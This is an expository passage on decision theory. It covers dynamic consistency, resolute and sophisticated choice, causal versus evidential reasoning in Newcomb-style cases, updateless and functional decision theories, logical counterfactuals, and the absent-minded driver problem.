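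Perhaps she updated in the wrong way. Cheng (2021), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, describes an alternative, maximum likelihood updating, in which she keeps only the priors under which what she has heard was most probable. That leaves the mixture of 30 amber balls, 60 blue and no green, so she bets on blue, as planned.

But this rule fails if a green ball pays nothing. In the worst case, the plan to bet on amber then has a 1/3 chance of winning and the plan to bet on blue has none, so she plans to bet on amber. After she hears "not green", maximum likelihood updating still leads her to bet on blue.

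Once she has heard "not green", the two games offer the same prizes. To keep her plan in both, she would have to bet on blue if a green ball would have paid $100 and on amber if it would have paid nothing. Her choice would then depend on a prize she can no longer win, which violates consequentialism. No way of updating avoids this dilemma as long as she ranks the plans as she does.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) keep dynamic consistency, which they take to require that an agent's updated preferences agree with the choices she made in advance. The drawback, as Kovach (2015) explains in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, is that her updated preferences depend on which options were available and what she chose earlier, as well as on what she has learned. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to a broader family of preferences that includes maxmin expected utility.

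Another way to achieve dynamic consistency is to require the agent's set of priors to be rectangular. A set is rectangular if any probability it allows for an observation can be combined with any probability it allows for the states given that observation. Bastianello and colleagues compare the priors to a panel of experts and restore dynamic consistency by adding experts until the panel is rectangular.

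In the urn, the probability of "not green" can be as low as 1/3, and so can the probability of amber given "not green". A rectangular set must therefore include a prior that gives amber a probability of 1/9, as if there were 10 amber balls, although she knows there are 30. With the enlarged set, betting on blue after "not green" has a worst-case chance of 0 even when green pays $100, so she plans to bet on amber from the start. She is now consistent, but only because she gave up the preference that caused the conflict by taking seriously a possibility she knows to be false.

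Hammond's theorem and its relatives rule out certain combinations of principles but don't establish which principle is wrong. Wakker lists several reactions to Hammond's result. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra gave up dynamic consistency, while Mark Machina and Edward McClennen gave up consequentialism. Others gave up the assumption that an agent should care only about the overall probability of each outcome, not about the stages by which chance produces it. A defender of expected utility can keep all of these principles and give up the preferences that conflict with them.

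A hitchhiker who uses expected utility must still choose between the principles. If he refuses to pay, he acts only on outcomes that are still possible, but he departs from the plan he judged best. If he pays, he follows the plan but lets an outcome that is no longer possible influence him. The theorems do not refute either choice.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A person whose best plan will later stop looking best can respond in three ways. A naive chooser adopts whichever plan looks best now, without asking whether she will carry it out, and reconsiders at each later step. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and picks the best plan among those she will follow. The economist Robert Strotz called this approach "consistent planning" in 1956. A resolute chooser, whom McClennen and Machina defend, picks the plan that is best in advance and follows it even when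 another act comes to look better.

Siniscalchi's example separates them if the agent can also take a safe option before the draw. The safe option pays $50 if the ball is amber or blue and $100 if it is green, so it is worth at least $50. Planning to bet on blue is worth at least $67 on average, and planning to bet on amber is worth at least $33.

- The naive chooser declines the safe option, intending to bet on blue, and then bets on amber. Her guaranteed average falls to $33.
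- The sophisticated chooser foresees that she would bet on amber, so she takes the safe $50.
- The resolute chooser declines the safe option and bets on blue, which guarantees her an average of $67.

In the hitchhiker problem, the results depend on what the driver can detect. The table gives the expected cost to each kind of chooser if the driver is right 99% of the time.

| Hitchhiker | Driver forecasts what he will do | Driver detects what he sincerely intends |
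|---|---|---|
| Naive | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Sophisticated | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Resolute | $10,990 | $10,990 |

The naive hitchhiker intends to pay, because paying is the best plan, but he changes his mind in the city. If the driver detects only intentions, his lack of foresight usually gets him a free ride. If she forecasts his conduct, she usually leaves him behind. The sophisticated hitchhiker knows that he won't pay, so he cannot intend to, and either driver usually leaves him behind. The resolute hitchhiker pays, and he is the only one of the three who usually gets home with either driver.

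A sophisticated agent thus correctly predicts what she will do, but this doesn't give her the best plan. Siniscalchi shows that her preferences before the draw are enough to reveal that she is sophisticated. If she wishes she could commit to blue but places no value on merely having the option of choosing it later, she shows that she expects to choose amber. This doesn't require the common picture of sophistication as a game between a person's earlier and later selves, in which each self treats the others' choices as given.

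It is less clear whether a person can be resolute just by deciding to be. Strotz thought she would need some device to bind her later self, but Machina and McClennen argue that she would not. On their view, a plan can give her a reason to act even after the possibilities that made it attractive can no longer happen.

Machina's best-known example is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one herself. She announces that heads means Abigail, and the coin lands heads. Benjamin points out that she prefers a toss to giving the treat to Abigail, so she ought to toss again. If the only outcomes that matter are those still possible, he seems to be right, and he could repeat the argument after every toss he lost.

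The mother sensibly refuses, because Benjamin has already had his chance. A consequentialist can agree with her by describing the outcomes more fully. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her", and the mother prefers the first. This reply works for the mother because she cares about fairness, but it doesn't help the hitchhiker, who cares only about his life and his money.

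Resolute choice also requires the agent to have views about decisions she will never face. Wakker imagines a coin toss that determines which of two menus she will choose from.

| If the coin lands heads | If the coin lands tails |
|---|---|
| X: an even chance of $112 or nothing | A: an even chance of $100 or nothing |
| Y: an even chance of $100 or nothing | B: $40 for certain |
| Z: $40 for certain | |

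The agent gives extra weight to certainty, as many people do, so she does not maximise expected utility. Wakker scores her best plan, X with A, at 26.0. Z with B scores 25.7 because it guarantees $40. Y with A scores 24.2, and Z with A scores 23.9.

Suppose the coin lands heads and X is unavailable. If she assumes that she would still have chosen A after tails, she should take Y. If she instead looks for the best complete plan without X, she should take Z, because under that plan she would have chosen B after tails. Economists had usually made the first assumption, but Wakker argues that a resolute agent should reconsider what she would have done after tails for each option she compares after heads. Otherwise the ranking of Y and Z would depend on X, which she can't have. In principle, she would have to do the same for every possibility that didn't occur in her life. Machina suggests that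 she can ignore those from long ago once they have little bearing on her future.

### When no new evidence arrives

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Arif Ahmed describes a case he calls Newcomb Insurance, where CDT's later recommendations differ from its plan even though the agent learns nothing about the world between her choices. Schwarz analyses the case in detail in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*.

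In one version of Newcomb's problem, the first box is empty and the second holds $100 if the predictor expected you to one-box. After choosing, but before you see what is inside, you must bet on whether the prediction was correct. A bet that it was correct wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. You are almost certain that the predictor foresaw your choice.

| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
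|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet "correct" | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet "correct" | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If you compare complete plans causally, neither plan that includes betting "correct" is acceptable, because whatever the predictor did, you would get $50 more by switching both your choice of boxes and your bet. Yet when you come to bet, you are almost sure that the prediction was correct, so CDT recommends betting that it was.

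EDT has no such conflict here. If the predictor is almost infallible, EDT values the four plans at about $125, $75, $25 and −$25, and at each stage it recommends the act in the $125 plan.

Ahmed uses the case against the dominance argument for two-boxing, which relies on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that a particular alternative would have left you better off. He contends that any reason to accept this principle for single acts is also a reason to accept it for sequences of acts. But in this case an agent who follows CDT chooses a sequence that she knows is worse than another, so he concludes that causal theorists have no good reason to accept the principle for single acts.

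Schwarz replies that the principle for single acts is to make the best of your present situation, and that at each stage you control only your present act. You should treat your later choice like another person's. Two people who defect in a prisoner's dilemma also know that they would both have done better by cooperating, but neither could have brought this about alone. Similarly, you cannot switch both boxes and bets with a single decision.

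This defence of CDT is coherent, but accepting it means giving up the idea that an agent with stable wishes and no new evidence will carry out the plan she considers best. The derivation at the start of this section does not guarantee that she will, because CDT holds fixed her current probabilities for what the predictor did, which depend on her beliefs about her own choices. Those beliefs differ depending on whether she compares complete plans or chooses one act at a time.

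Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, adds the option of tossing a coin to decide how many boxes to take, where the predictor cannot foresee how the coin will land. His version of CDT recommends the best of the ratifiable acts, which are those that still look best once you have decided on them. If you choose a complete plan, the only ratifiable one is to toss the coin and bet "wrong". The box is then full half the time, and the plan is worth $75 on average. If you choose one act at a time, you can one-box and then bet "correct", for $125. You therefore do better when you cannot settle both choices at once. Schwarz argues that this happens because the predictor responds to what you can rationally intend, and choosing in stages lets you intend to one-box.

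A more permissive version of CDT avoids this mismatch by accepting any act that passes the test. Schwarz proves that if a plan passes as a whole, each of its acts also passes when the agent reaches it, except in some unusual cases where she cannot tell what she would later do.

In a comment on the post, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow describes a case more troubling for causal theorists. You choose one of three boxes, A, B or C. You may then keep it or pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has forecast which box you will end up with and left that box empty. It has put $100 in the next box and a bill for $100 in the one after that.

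Suppose you have chosen A, and let x be your probability that you will keep it. Under CDT, keeping it scores 100x − 100 and exchanging it scores 100x − 60. Exchanging is $40 better whatever x is, so you pay $60 for B, which is empty and which you could have chosen for free at the start. The same happens whichever box you choose first.

Schwarz agrees that the case is worrying. He notes that if you choose the first box at random and then see which one you have, you learn something between the two choices, so the case may fall outside his results. But you expected to learn which box you had, and could foresee that you would pay to exchange it whichever it was. An agent who follows EDT keeps her first box and saves the $60, because she expects whichever box she ends up with to be empty.

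## How updateless decision rules compute a choice

A resolute chooser carries out the plan she judged best in advance, but someone who meets Omega without warning has no such plan. If she follows an updateless rule, she works out after the observation which response would have scored best before it. The several procedures for doing this differ in whether they score single responses or whole policies, and in what they treat as changing with the agent's choice.

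### UDT 1.0: one response at a time

Wei Dai published the first version of updateless decision theory, now called UDT 1.0, in August 2009. Demski and colleagues give a formula for it. When the agent observes o, she gives each available act a the score

UDT 1.0 score of a = E(U | I respond to o with a)

and performs the act with the highest score. E is an expectation under the prior. EDT's score looks similar, since it is E(U | o, a), but EDT conditions on the observation having occurred. UDT 1.0 conditions only on how she responds to o, which is a fact about her even in branches where she never observes o.

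In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent supposes "I respond to tails by paying" and still gives heads and tails equal probability. Paying therefore has the same expected value as before the toss, $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of zero. She knows the coin landed tails, but she uses this only to identify which response she is choosing.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) describes the agent as a program, S, that receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return a string Y. The world is a larger program that runs S as a subroutine, perhaps in several places. For each possible Y, S works out how the world program would run if S returned Y on input X. This includes the effects through any other subroutine whose output has to match, such as a differently written program that always gives the same answers as S.

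Counterfactual mugging then takes only a few lines of code. On tails, the world program runs S on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S returns "pay". On heads, it runs Omega's forecasting routine, which examines S, and adds $10,000 if the routine forecasts that S would return "pay" on "tails". (Dai has heads and tails the other way round.) S must estimate how its output relates to the forecast. Paying scores higher if returning "pay" rather than "refuse" raises the chance of a "pay" forecast by more than one percentage point. At exactly one point, the expected gain of 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 equals the expected cost of 0.5 × $100.

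Dai hands this estimate to a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that he leaves unspecified. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as a function M(X, Y, H), the probability that the world program would have the execution history H if the algorithm returned Y on input X. The score of Y is then

Σₕ M(X, Y, H) × U(H)

where the sum runs over the possible histories. This is ordinary expected utility once M is given, but neither writer explains how to calculate M.

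No step in the procedure updates on X, yet the results often look as if one did. Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one by one without putting them back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. It scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. Suppose the first ball was red, so that a Bayesian would say 4/9. UDT 1.0 considers stating some number q in response to "one red ball so far". This response matters only in the half of cases where the first ball is red, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is red too. The part of the score that depends on q is therefore

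0.5 × (4/9 × log q + 5/9 × log(1 − q))

which is highest at q = 4/9, the Bayesian answer. As in the student's case, the factor of 0.5 doesn't affect which response is best, so Dai sees no need to set the probabilities of the other branches to zero and rescale the rest.

### Where scoring one response goes wrong

By February 2010, Dai had noticed that UDT 1.0 can fail when an agent has to coordinate with herself. Demski and colleagues illustrate this failure with an example in which an experimenter asks an agent to press either a red or a green button. He then erases her memory of the press, tells her that this is the second request, and asks again. She gets $10 if she presses green both times, $5 if she presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. She knows these terms throughout.

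Consider the second request. Let g be her prior probability of pressing green at the first request, and suppose for now that her response to one request tells her nothing about her response to the other. Then

Score of green = 10 × g

Score of red = 5 × (1 − g)

Green scores higher only if g is above 1/3. If g is 0.2, green scores $2 and red scores $4, so she presses red. If she has the same doubts about the second request when she answers the first, she presses red then too. She leaves with $5, and her low expectation of pressing green proves accurate.

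She can't correct this by her own reasoning, because pressing red at one request is best if she presses red at the other. UDT 1.0 ensures that she can't do better by changing a single response, but she might do better by changing two at once.

The failure depends on the experimenter telling her which request it is. If the two requests looked identical, they would count as one observation, so she would choose a single response to both and compare $10 for green with $5 for red. Being told which request it is can therefore cost her $5, even though this information has no bearing on the payoffs.

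She would also be safe if she thought her two responses were closely correlated. If pressing either colour makes her 90% confident of pressing the same colour at the other request, green scores $9 and red $4.50. But a strong correlation does harm when the responses ought to differ. In Dai's own example, two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, each choose A or B, and each gets $10 only if the letters differ. A copy who expects the other to choose the same letter expects $0 from either choice. The copies would succeed if copy 1's mathematical intuition implied that copy 2 would choose B, and copy 2's implied that copy 1 would choose A, but UDT 1.0 doesn't guarantee this.

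### UDT 1.1: the whole policy

Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, gives each policy π the score

UDT 1.1 score of π = E(U | my policy is π)

again under the prior. The agent finds the policy with the highest score, looks up what it assigns to the observation she has made, and does that. The search for the best policy doesn't use the observation at all, so, as McAllister notes, an agent that remembers the result never has to repeat the calculation.

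For the two buttons, the scores are simply the payoffs.

| First request | Second request | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | $10 |
| Green | Red | $0 |
| Red | Green | $0 |
| Red | Red | $5 |

She presses green both times. Her doubts about the other request no longer matter, because each policy specifies both responses. When the two copies have to choose different letters, two policies tie for best, so the copies must also break ties the same way, such as by alphabetical order.

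In counterfactual mugging, the agent has a choice only after tails. To see how the rule can select different actions after different observations, suppose she can also give Omega $100 after heads, without affecting the reward.

| Told "heads" | Told "tails" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the $100 | Refuse | $0 |
| Keep the $100 | Pay | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 |
| Give $100 | Refuse | −0.5 × 100 = −$50 |
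| Give $100 | Pay | 0.5 × 9,900 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,900 |

The second row scores highest. If Omega then says "tails", she looks up that entry and pays. If it says "heads", she keeps her $100 and collects the reward.

The drawback of scoring whole policies is that their number grows quickly with the number of observations, whereas UDT 1.0 scores only the acts available after the observation that occurred. Demski and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a powerful agent that fixes all its responses in one computation, since a realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it meets a situation. They therefore continue to study UDT 1.0 despite its fault.

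### Timeless and functional decision theory

Dai was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's early writing on timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky set out at length in 2010. A follower of TDT acts as if she were choosing the output of an abstract computation that her twin also carries out and a good predictor has modelled. She therefore cooperates with her twin and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. But she updates on what she has seen. When Omega tells her that the coin landed tails, her computation still determines what Omega would have paid on heads, but heads now has probability zero. Paying has an expected value of −$100, so she refuses. Dai kept the idea of choosing a computation's output but dropped the updating.

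Functional decision theory (FDT), the later theory of Yudkowsky and Soares, leaves it out too. Its central idea is subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. The systems need not influence each other or share a history. For example, a working calculator on the far side of the universe would give the same answers as ours.

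Causal dependence is a special case. If a clerk in Paris copies down whatever a calculator displays, what she writes also depends on the sum. Coincidence doesn't count as dependence. If her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink had she bought a green one.

This distinction lets an FDT agent take one box but still smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Because the lesion, unlike the predictor, doesn't model her decision, she holds the chance of cancer fixed when she considers smoking. Yudkowsky defends treating the problems differently by imagining that a causal agent is offered the chance to bind herself in each. She would bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction, but she would decline to bind herself not to smoke, even before any cancer had developed. So the two problems differ under CDT too, at least before the prediction.

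An FDT agent goes through these steps:

1. She starts with a graph of what depends on what, including a node for the output of her decision function on the observation she has made.
2. For each act, she sets that node to the act and recomputes everything that depends on it, including her own movements and other people's predictions of them.
3. She performs the act with the highest expected utility.

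An agent who follows FDT in Newcomb's problem can be almost certain that she will take one box, and hence 99% confident that the second box is full. This confidence gives her no reason to switch to taking both. To evaluate taking both, she sets the node for her decision procedure's output to "both", and the prediction changes with it. On that supposition the second box is 99% likely to be empty, so taking both still has an expected value of $11,000.

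Seeing the contents of a glass box changes which node she sets, but not the probabilities she starts from. If the predictor forecasts the response to a full box and she sees a full box, she sets the output for "full" to each act in turn. Provided she would take both boxes on finding the second one empty, taking only the full box scores $990,010 and taking both scores $11,000, the same as the corresponding policies in the earlier table. If the predictor instead forecasts the response to an empty box, the prediction doesn't depend on the node for "full", so she takes both.

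The steps above score one act for the current observation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form of FDT that scores whole policies, though they say the difference matters only in certain multi-agent problems. It also matters in the two-button problem if each request has its own node. Unless the graph makes those nodes dependent, setting the second to "green" leaves the chance of green at the first request at g. The one-act form therefore recommends red whenever g is below 1/3, as UDT 1.0 does without the correlation. The whole-policy form recommends green at both requests, as UDT 1.1 does.

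### Whether to update, and which dependence to count

CDT and FDT differ in two ways that people often conflate. The first is whether the agent updates on her observations before scoring her options. The second is what she supposes to vary with her choice: what the choice is evidence about, what it causes, or what logically depends on it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) treats these as separate questions, and combining their possible answers gives six decision rules.

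Their graphs have a node for the agent's act and another for her policy, which is the mechanism that produces the act. In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from the policy to the act and, through the predictor's method, to the prediction. Under EDT, the agent conditions on her act, which tells her about her policy and so about the prediction. Under CDT, she intervenes on the act, which cuts the arrow from the policy to the act and leaves the prediction unchanged. If she intervened on the policy instead, both the act and the prediction would change.

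In the grid below, E is the expected utility, a the act, o the observation and π the policy.

| | Evidential | Causal | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | EDT: E(U given a and o) | CDT: E(U given do(a) and o) | Updateful FDT: the same as CDT, in a logical graph |
| Updateless | Updateless EDT: E(U given π) | Updateless CDT: E(U given do(π)) | FDT: the same as updateless CDT, in a logical graph |

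A logical graph includes the function the agent computes, with arrows to everything whose behaviour depends on it. For simplicity, MacDermott and colleagues use the whole-policy form of FDT. They stress that choosing one act at a time is not the same as updating, since the one-act form doesn't condition on the observation either.

In the glass-box problem, the predictor forecasts how the agent will respond to a full box, and the agent sees a full box.

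| Rule | Newcomb's problem | Glass boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Take one | Take both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Take both | Take both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Take one | Take both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Take one | Take one | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Take one | Take one | Defect |
| FDT | Take one | Take one | Cooperate |

With the glass boxes, only whether a rule updates matters. All three updateful rules recommend taking both boxes and all three updateless ones recommend taking one, so an agent doesn't need a logical notion of dependence to leave the $1,000 behind. In the twin case, only how a rule defines dependence matters. Under updateless CDT, the agent and her twin have a common cause, such as shared source code. If she imagines changing how her own copy of the code turned out, her twin's copy stays the same, so she defects. In FDT's graph, one function determines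 what both copies do, so changing its output changes both agents' actions.

MacDermott and colleagues hold that updatelessness can make a difference only when an agent's choice may depend on an observation. Newcomb's original problem doesn't fit this claim so neatly. The agent observes nothing relevant, yet CDT recommends taking two boxes and their updateless CDT recommends taking one. This is because updateless CDT makes two changes to CDT. It doesn't update on observations, and it intervenes on the agent's policy, which the predictor has examined, instead of her act. The second change is enough to reverse a causal agent's choice even when she has nothing to update on. An evidential agent can't separate the two changes in this way, because her act is evidence of her policy.

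MacDermott and colleagues know of no earlier statement of updateful FDT, although they think it resembles a theory the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn published in 2012. TDT seems to belong in the same cell, since a follower of TDT updates and takes logical dependence into account. Updateful FDT and EDT agree in all three columns of the table but should recommend different choices in XOR blackmail, because the presence of termites doesn't depend on the homeowner's decision function in any sense.

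Dai's UDT is harder to classify. Its formula conditions on the agent's response, which looks evidential, and Demski and colleagues read it that way. But Dai described the logical consequences of an output, so MacDermott and colleagues prefer to group UDT with FDT. The smoking lesion problem might distinguish the two readings. If the lesion influences which policy people follow, a policy of smoking is evidence of having the lesion, and updateless EDT can recommend abstaining unless the tickle defence applies. The logical reading recommends smoking. Neither UDT nor FDT is defined precisely enough to settle the comparison.

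The rules also differ in how an agent could learn what she needs to know. For EDT, she could watch similar people face the same problem and record what they saw, what they did and how they fared. For CDT, she would need an experiment in which an experimenter assigns acts at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would assign policies instead, early enough for the predictor to examine them. Nobody knows what the corresponding experiment for FDT would be. One can imagine all copies of a program giving a different answer than they do, but an experimenter can't change what a mathematical function returns.

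### Supposing that a function returned something else

The same difficulty affects the calculation itself. If an agent's decision function returns "take one" when the second box is full, that output is logically necessary. To score "take both", she has to suppose that the same function returns something else on the same input, which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible, and its consequences are often called logical counterfactuals in this literature.

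The open question is what else would be true if the output of the agent's calculation were different. The rules also refer to themselves, since an FDT agent's graph contains a node for the output of the calculation she is performing, and UDT's formulas refer to the policy they define. This self-reference isn't the difficulty. Programmers can write programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves, a technique called quining, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a program can represent its own output without yet knowing what it is.

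The five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss in *Embedded Agency*, shows how badly an obvious answer can fail. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It is a program that can read its own code and its world's code. It searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

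Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of S would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in classical logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false. So if S has a proof, S is true.

The agent's proof system can carry out this reasoning too. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" can also prove S. So S has a proof, and given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

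The sentence the agent proved about what happens if it takes the $10 is true because it doesn't take the $10, but this doesn't help it choose. The agent needed to know what it would have got by taking the $10, which "if" in classical logic doesn't express.

Replacing proof with probability helps only while the agent is unsure what it will do. Demski and colleagues read the condition in UDT's formula as "I do a", stated in the agent's own terms. An agent that hasn't yet worked out its policy can give each such statement a positive probability, which makes the scores well defined. Once it is certain which act it will take, the scores of the other acts are undefined, as EDT's were with an infallible predictor.

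Conditioning on an action can mislead even when the action has a small positive probability. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If you learned that she took the $1, you would suspect she had a good reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. Her expected payoff conditional on taking the $1 may so be high, even though taking it in the actual circumstances would have left her poorer. They therefore reject ordinary conditional probability as an account of what would happen if she took the $1.

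Another treatment keeps every act possible through the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't perform some act immediately performs it. If the agent's proof system proves only truths, it can therefore never prove that the agent won't perform a given act. This blocks the argument about the $5. To show that finding a proof of S would lead it to take the $5, the agent would have to rule out that the chicken rule would make it take the $10. That would require proving its own system consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents. But the rule only stops the agent from foreseeing its own choice. It doesn't determine which other facts should change when the agent supposes that it chooses differently.

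The agent could also act at random now and then, so that every act really has a positive probability. Suppose someone facing Newcomb's opaque boxes normally takes one, but a random device occasionally makes her take both. The predictor foresees her deliberate choices with 99% accuracy but can't foresee the device. The second box is still 99% likely to be full when she takes both, because she does so only when the device makes her. Her expected value given that she takes both is therefore $991,000, compared with $990,000 for taking one, so she switches to taking both. She then takes one box only when the device makes her, and the second box is nearly always empty. Taking one is now worth $10,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both, so she keeps taking both and usually gets only $1,000. The device has given her accurate probabilities for what happens when something overrides her decision,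 but she wanted to know what would happen if her reasoning reached a different conclusion.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider replacing the impossible supposition with the question "What if I had used another decision function?", but this ends up requiring the same supposition. Using another function is not contradictory in itself. However, the predictor examined the function the agent actually uses. To keep the prediction consistent with her act, she must suppose that everyone who modelled her actual function got the other function's answers.

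They also consider an operator that would take any mathematical sentence and return the probabilities that would hold if it were true. For instance, it would have to give the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false. Nobody knows how to define this operator, so they assume that the agent already has a graph showing how changes in each function's output would affect everything else, and apply the ordinary method of causal intervention to it. Their calculations work given such a graph, but they call finding these graphs perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Dai's proposal had the same gap eight years earlier, since it relied on a mathematical intuition that he did not specify.

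They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since the mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent who understands her own theory can be almost certain what it will tell her to do. They argue more convincingly that she needs to know only how other people's predictions would differ if her decision did, not how to handle impossible suppositions in general. People do this fairly well in everyday life.

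Updateless EDT doesn't need a graph of logical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it needs only ordinary conditional probabilities and seems to disagree with FDT only in cases such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider poorly defined. However, an agent who is certain of her own policy can't condition on having another. Updateless CDT avoids this problem, because an intervention doesn't need the policy to have a positive probability, but its followers defect against their twins.

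The gap matters little in the predictor cases, because each problem's description includes how the prediction depends on the agent's response. We can use this to fill in the table of policies, as with Omega's coin. An agent who had to work out for herself which parts of the world depend on her decision function would have no such description.

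## Reaching the same policies by changing beliefs about where one is

An agent who follows CDT doesn't need a theory of logical dependence, because she considers only what her act causes. As Neal argued, she may be a simulation run by Newcomb's predictor, in which case her choice causally affects what goes into the second box. If this idea works in general, an agent could keep CDT, go on updating, and still choose the policy that was best ex ante.

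The idea depends on self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about one's own place in the world. For example, a passenger who wakes up on a train may know the whole timetable but not which station she is looking at.

### The absent-minded driver

The standard example, which has no predictor, comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

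If he plans always to exit, he gets 0, and if he plans always to continue, he gets 1. He does better by leaving the choice to chance at each junction. If he continues with probability p,

Value of the plan = 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* counts the case as Newcomb-like because the driver's two choices are correlated, although only his poor memory links them.

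When the driver reaches a junction, his credence that it is the first depends on whether he uses thirding or halfing. Suppose he expects to follow his plan. Over many drives, he would reach the first junction every time and the second two times in three, so 3/5 of the junctions he reached would be first ones. If he uses thirding, his credence is therefore 3/5. If he uses halfing, he gives each complete drive the same probability as he did in the bar, because he was bound to reach at least one junction. He then divides each drive's probability equally among its junctions. A third of drives end at the first exit and two thirds include both junctions, so his credence in the first is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

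(The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she never remembers an earlier waking. When she wakes, halfers say that her credence in heads should be 1/2, and thirders say 1/3.)

Under CDT, the driver holds fixed what he would do at the other junction. With thirding, his scores are:

Exit = 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

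Continue = 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The scores are equal, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. With halfing, the score is 4/3 for exiting and 5/3 for continuing, so he would prefer to continue with certainty.

Thirding leads the driver to a worse plan, however, if he assumes that he would do the same at the other junction as he does now. Piccione and Rubinstein show that he would then stick only to continuing with probability 4/9, which is worth less than the best plan. An evidential agent naturally makes this assumption, and halfing works better for her. It leaves the probabilities of complete drives unchanged, so she again values a plan at 4p − 3p². *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies EDT paired with a generalised form of halfing and CDT paired with a generalised form of thirding.

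| Reasoning at the junction | Chance of continuing in a stable plan | Value of that plan |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| CDT with halfing | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Both choices change together, with thirding | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| EDT with halfing | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Halfing can also cost a causal agent money. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a driver will meet one junction or two identical ones, and she plans to drive past every junction she meets. At each one, someone offers her a bet that wins $1.10 if there is only one junction and loses $1 if there are two. A halfer thinks the chance of each is 1/2, so she accepts every time. She wins $1.10 on half her drives and loses $2 on the other half.

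Piccione and Rubinstein had no firm view on how to resolve the driver's case. They mention the possibility that "this is the second junction" is a state whose probability depends on the driver's own choice, which resembles the trouble with Savage's framework in predictor cases. Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but are not inconsistent. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* rejects the set-up, arguing that a well-formed decision problem never treats two successive choices as the same point of decision.

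Even with thirding, CDT may also approve of worse plans. Change the payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for passing both. Always continuing is best, but a driver who expects always to exit is sure that he is at the first junction. If he continued, he would expect to exit at the next one and get 0, so he exits and gets 1. Taylor (2016), in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, shows that for a broad class of problems the best policy always passes this test, but passing it doesn't guarantee that a policy is best. (SIA, the self-indication assumption, is another name for thirding.)

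### A predictor that only sometimes simulates

If Newcomb's predictor always runs one perfect simulation, halfers and thirders agree that you should be 50% confident that you are the simulation, which gives Neal's advantage of $499,500 for one-boxing. They disagree when only some predictions use a simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads it fills the second box at random, and on tails it simulates you and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. The predictor is therefore right 75% of the time, and a policy of one-boxing is worth $750,000, compared with $251,000 for two-boxing.

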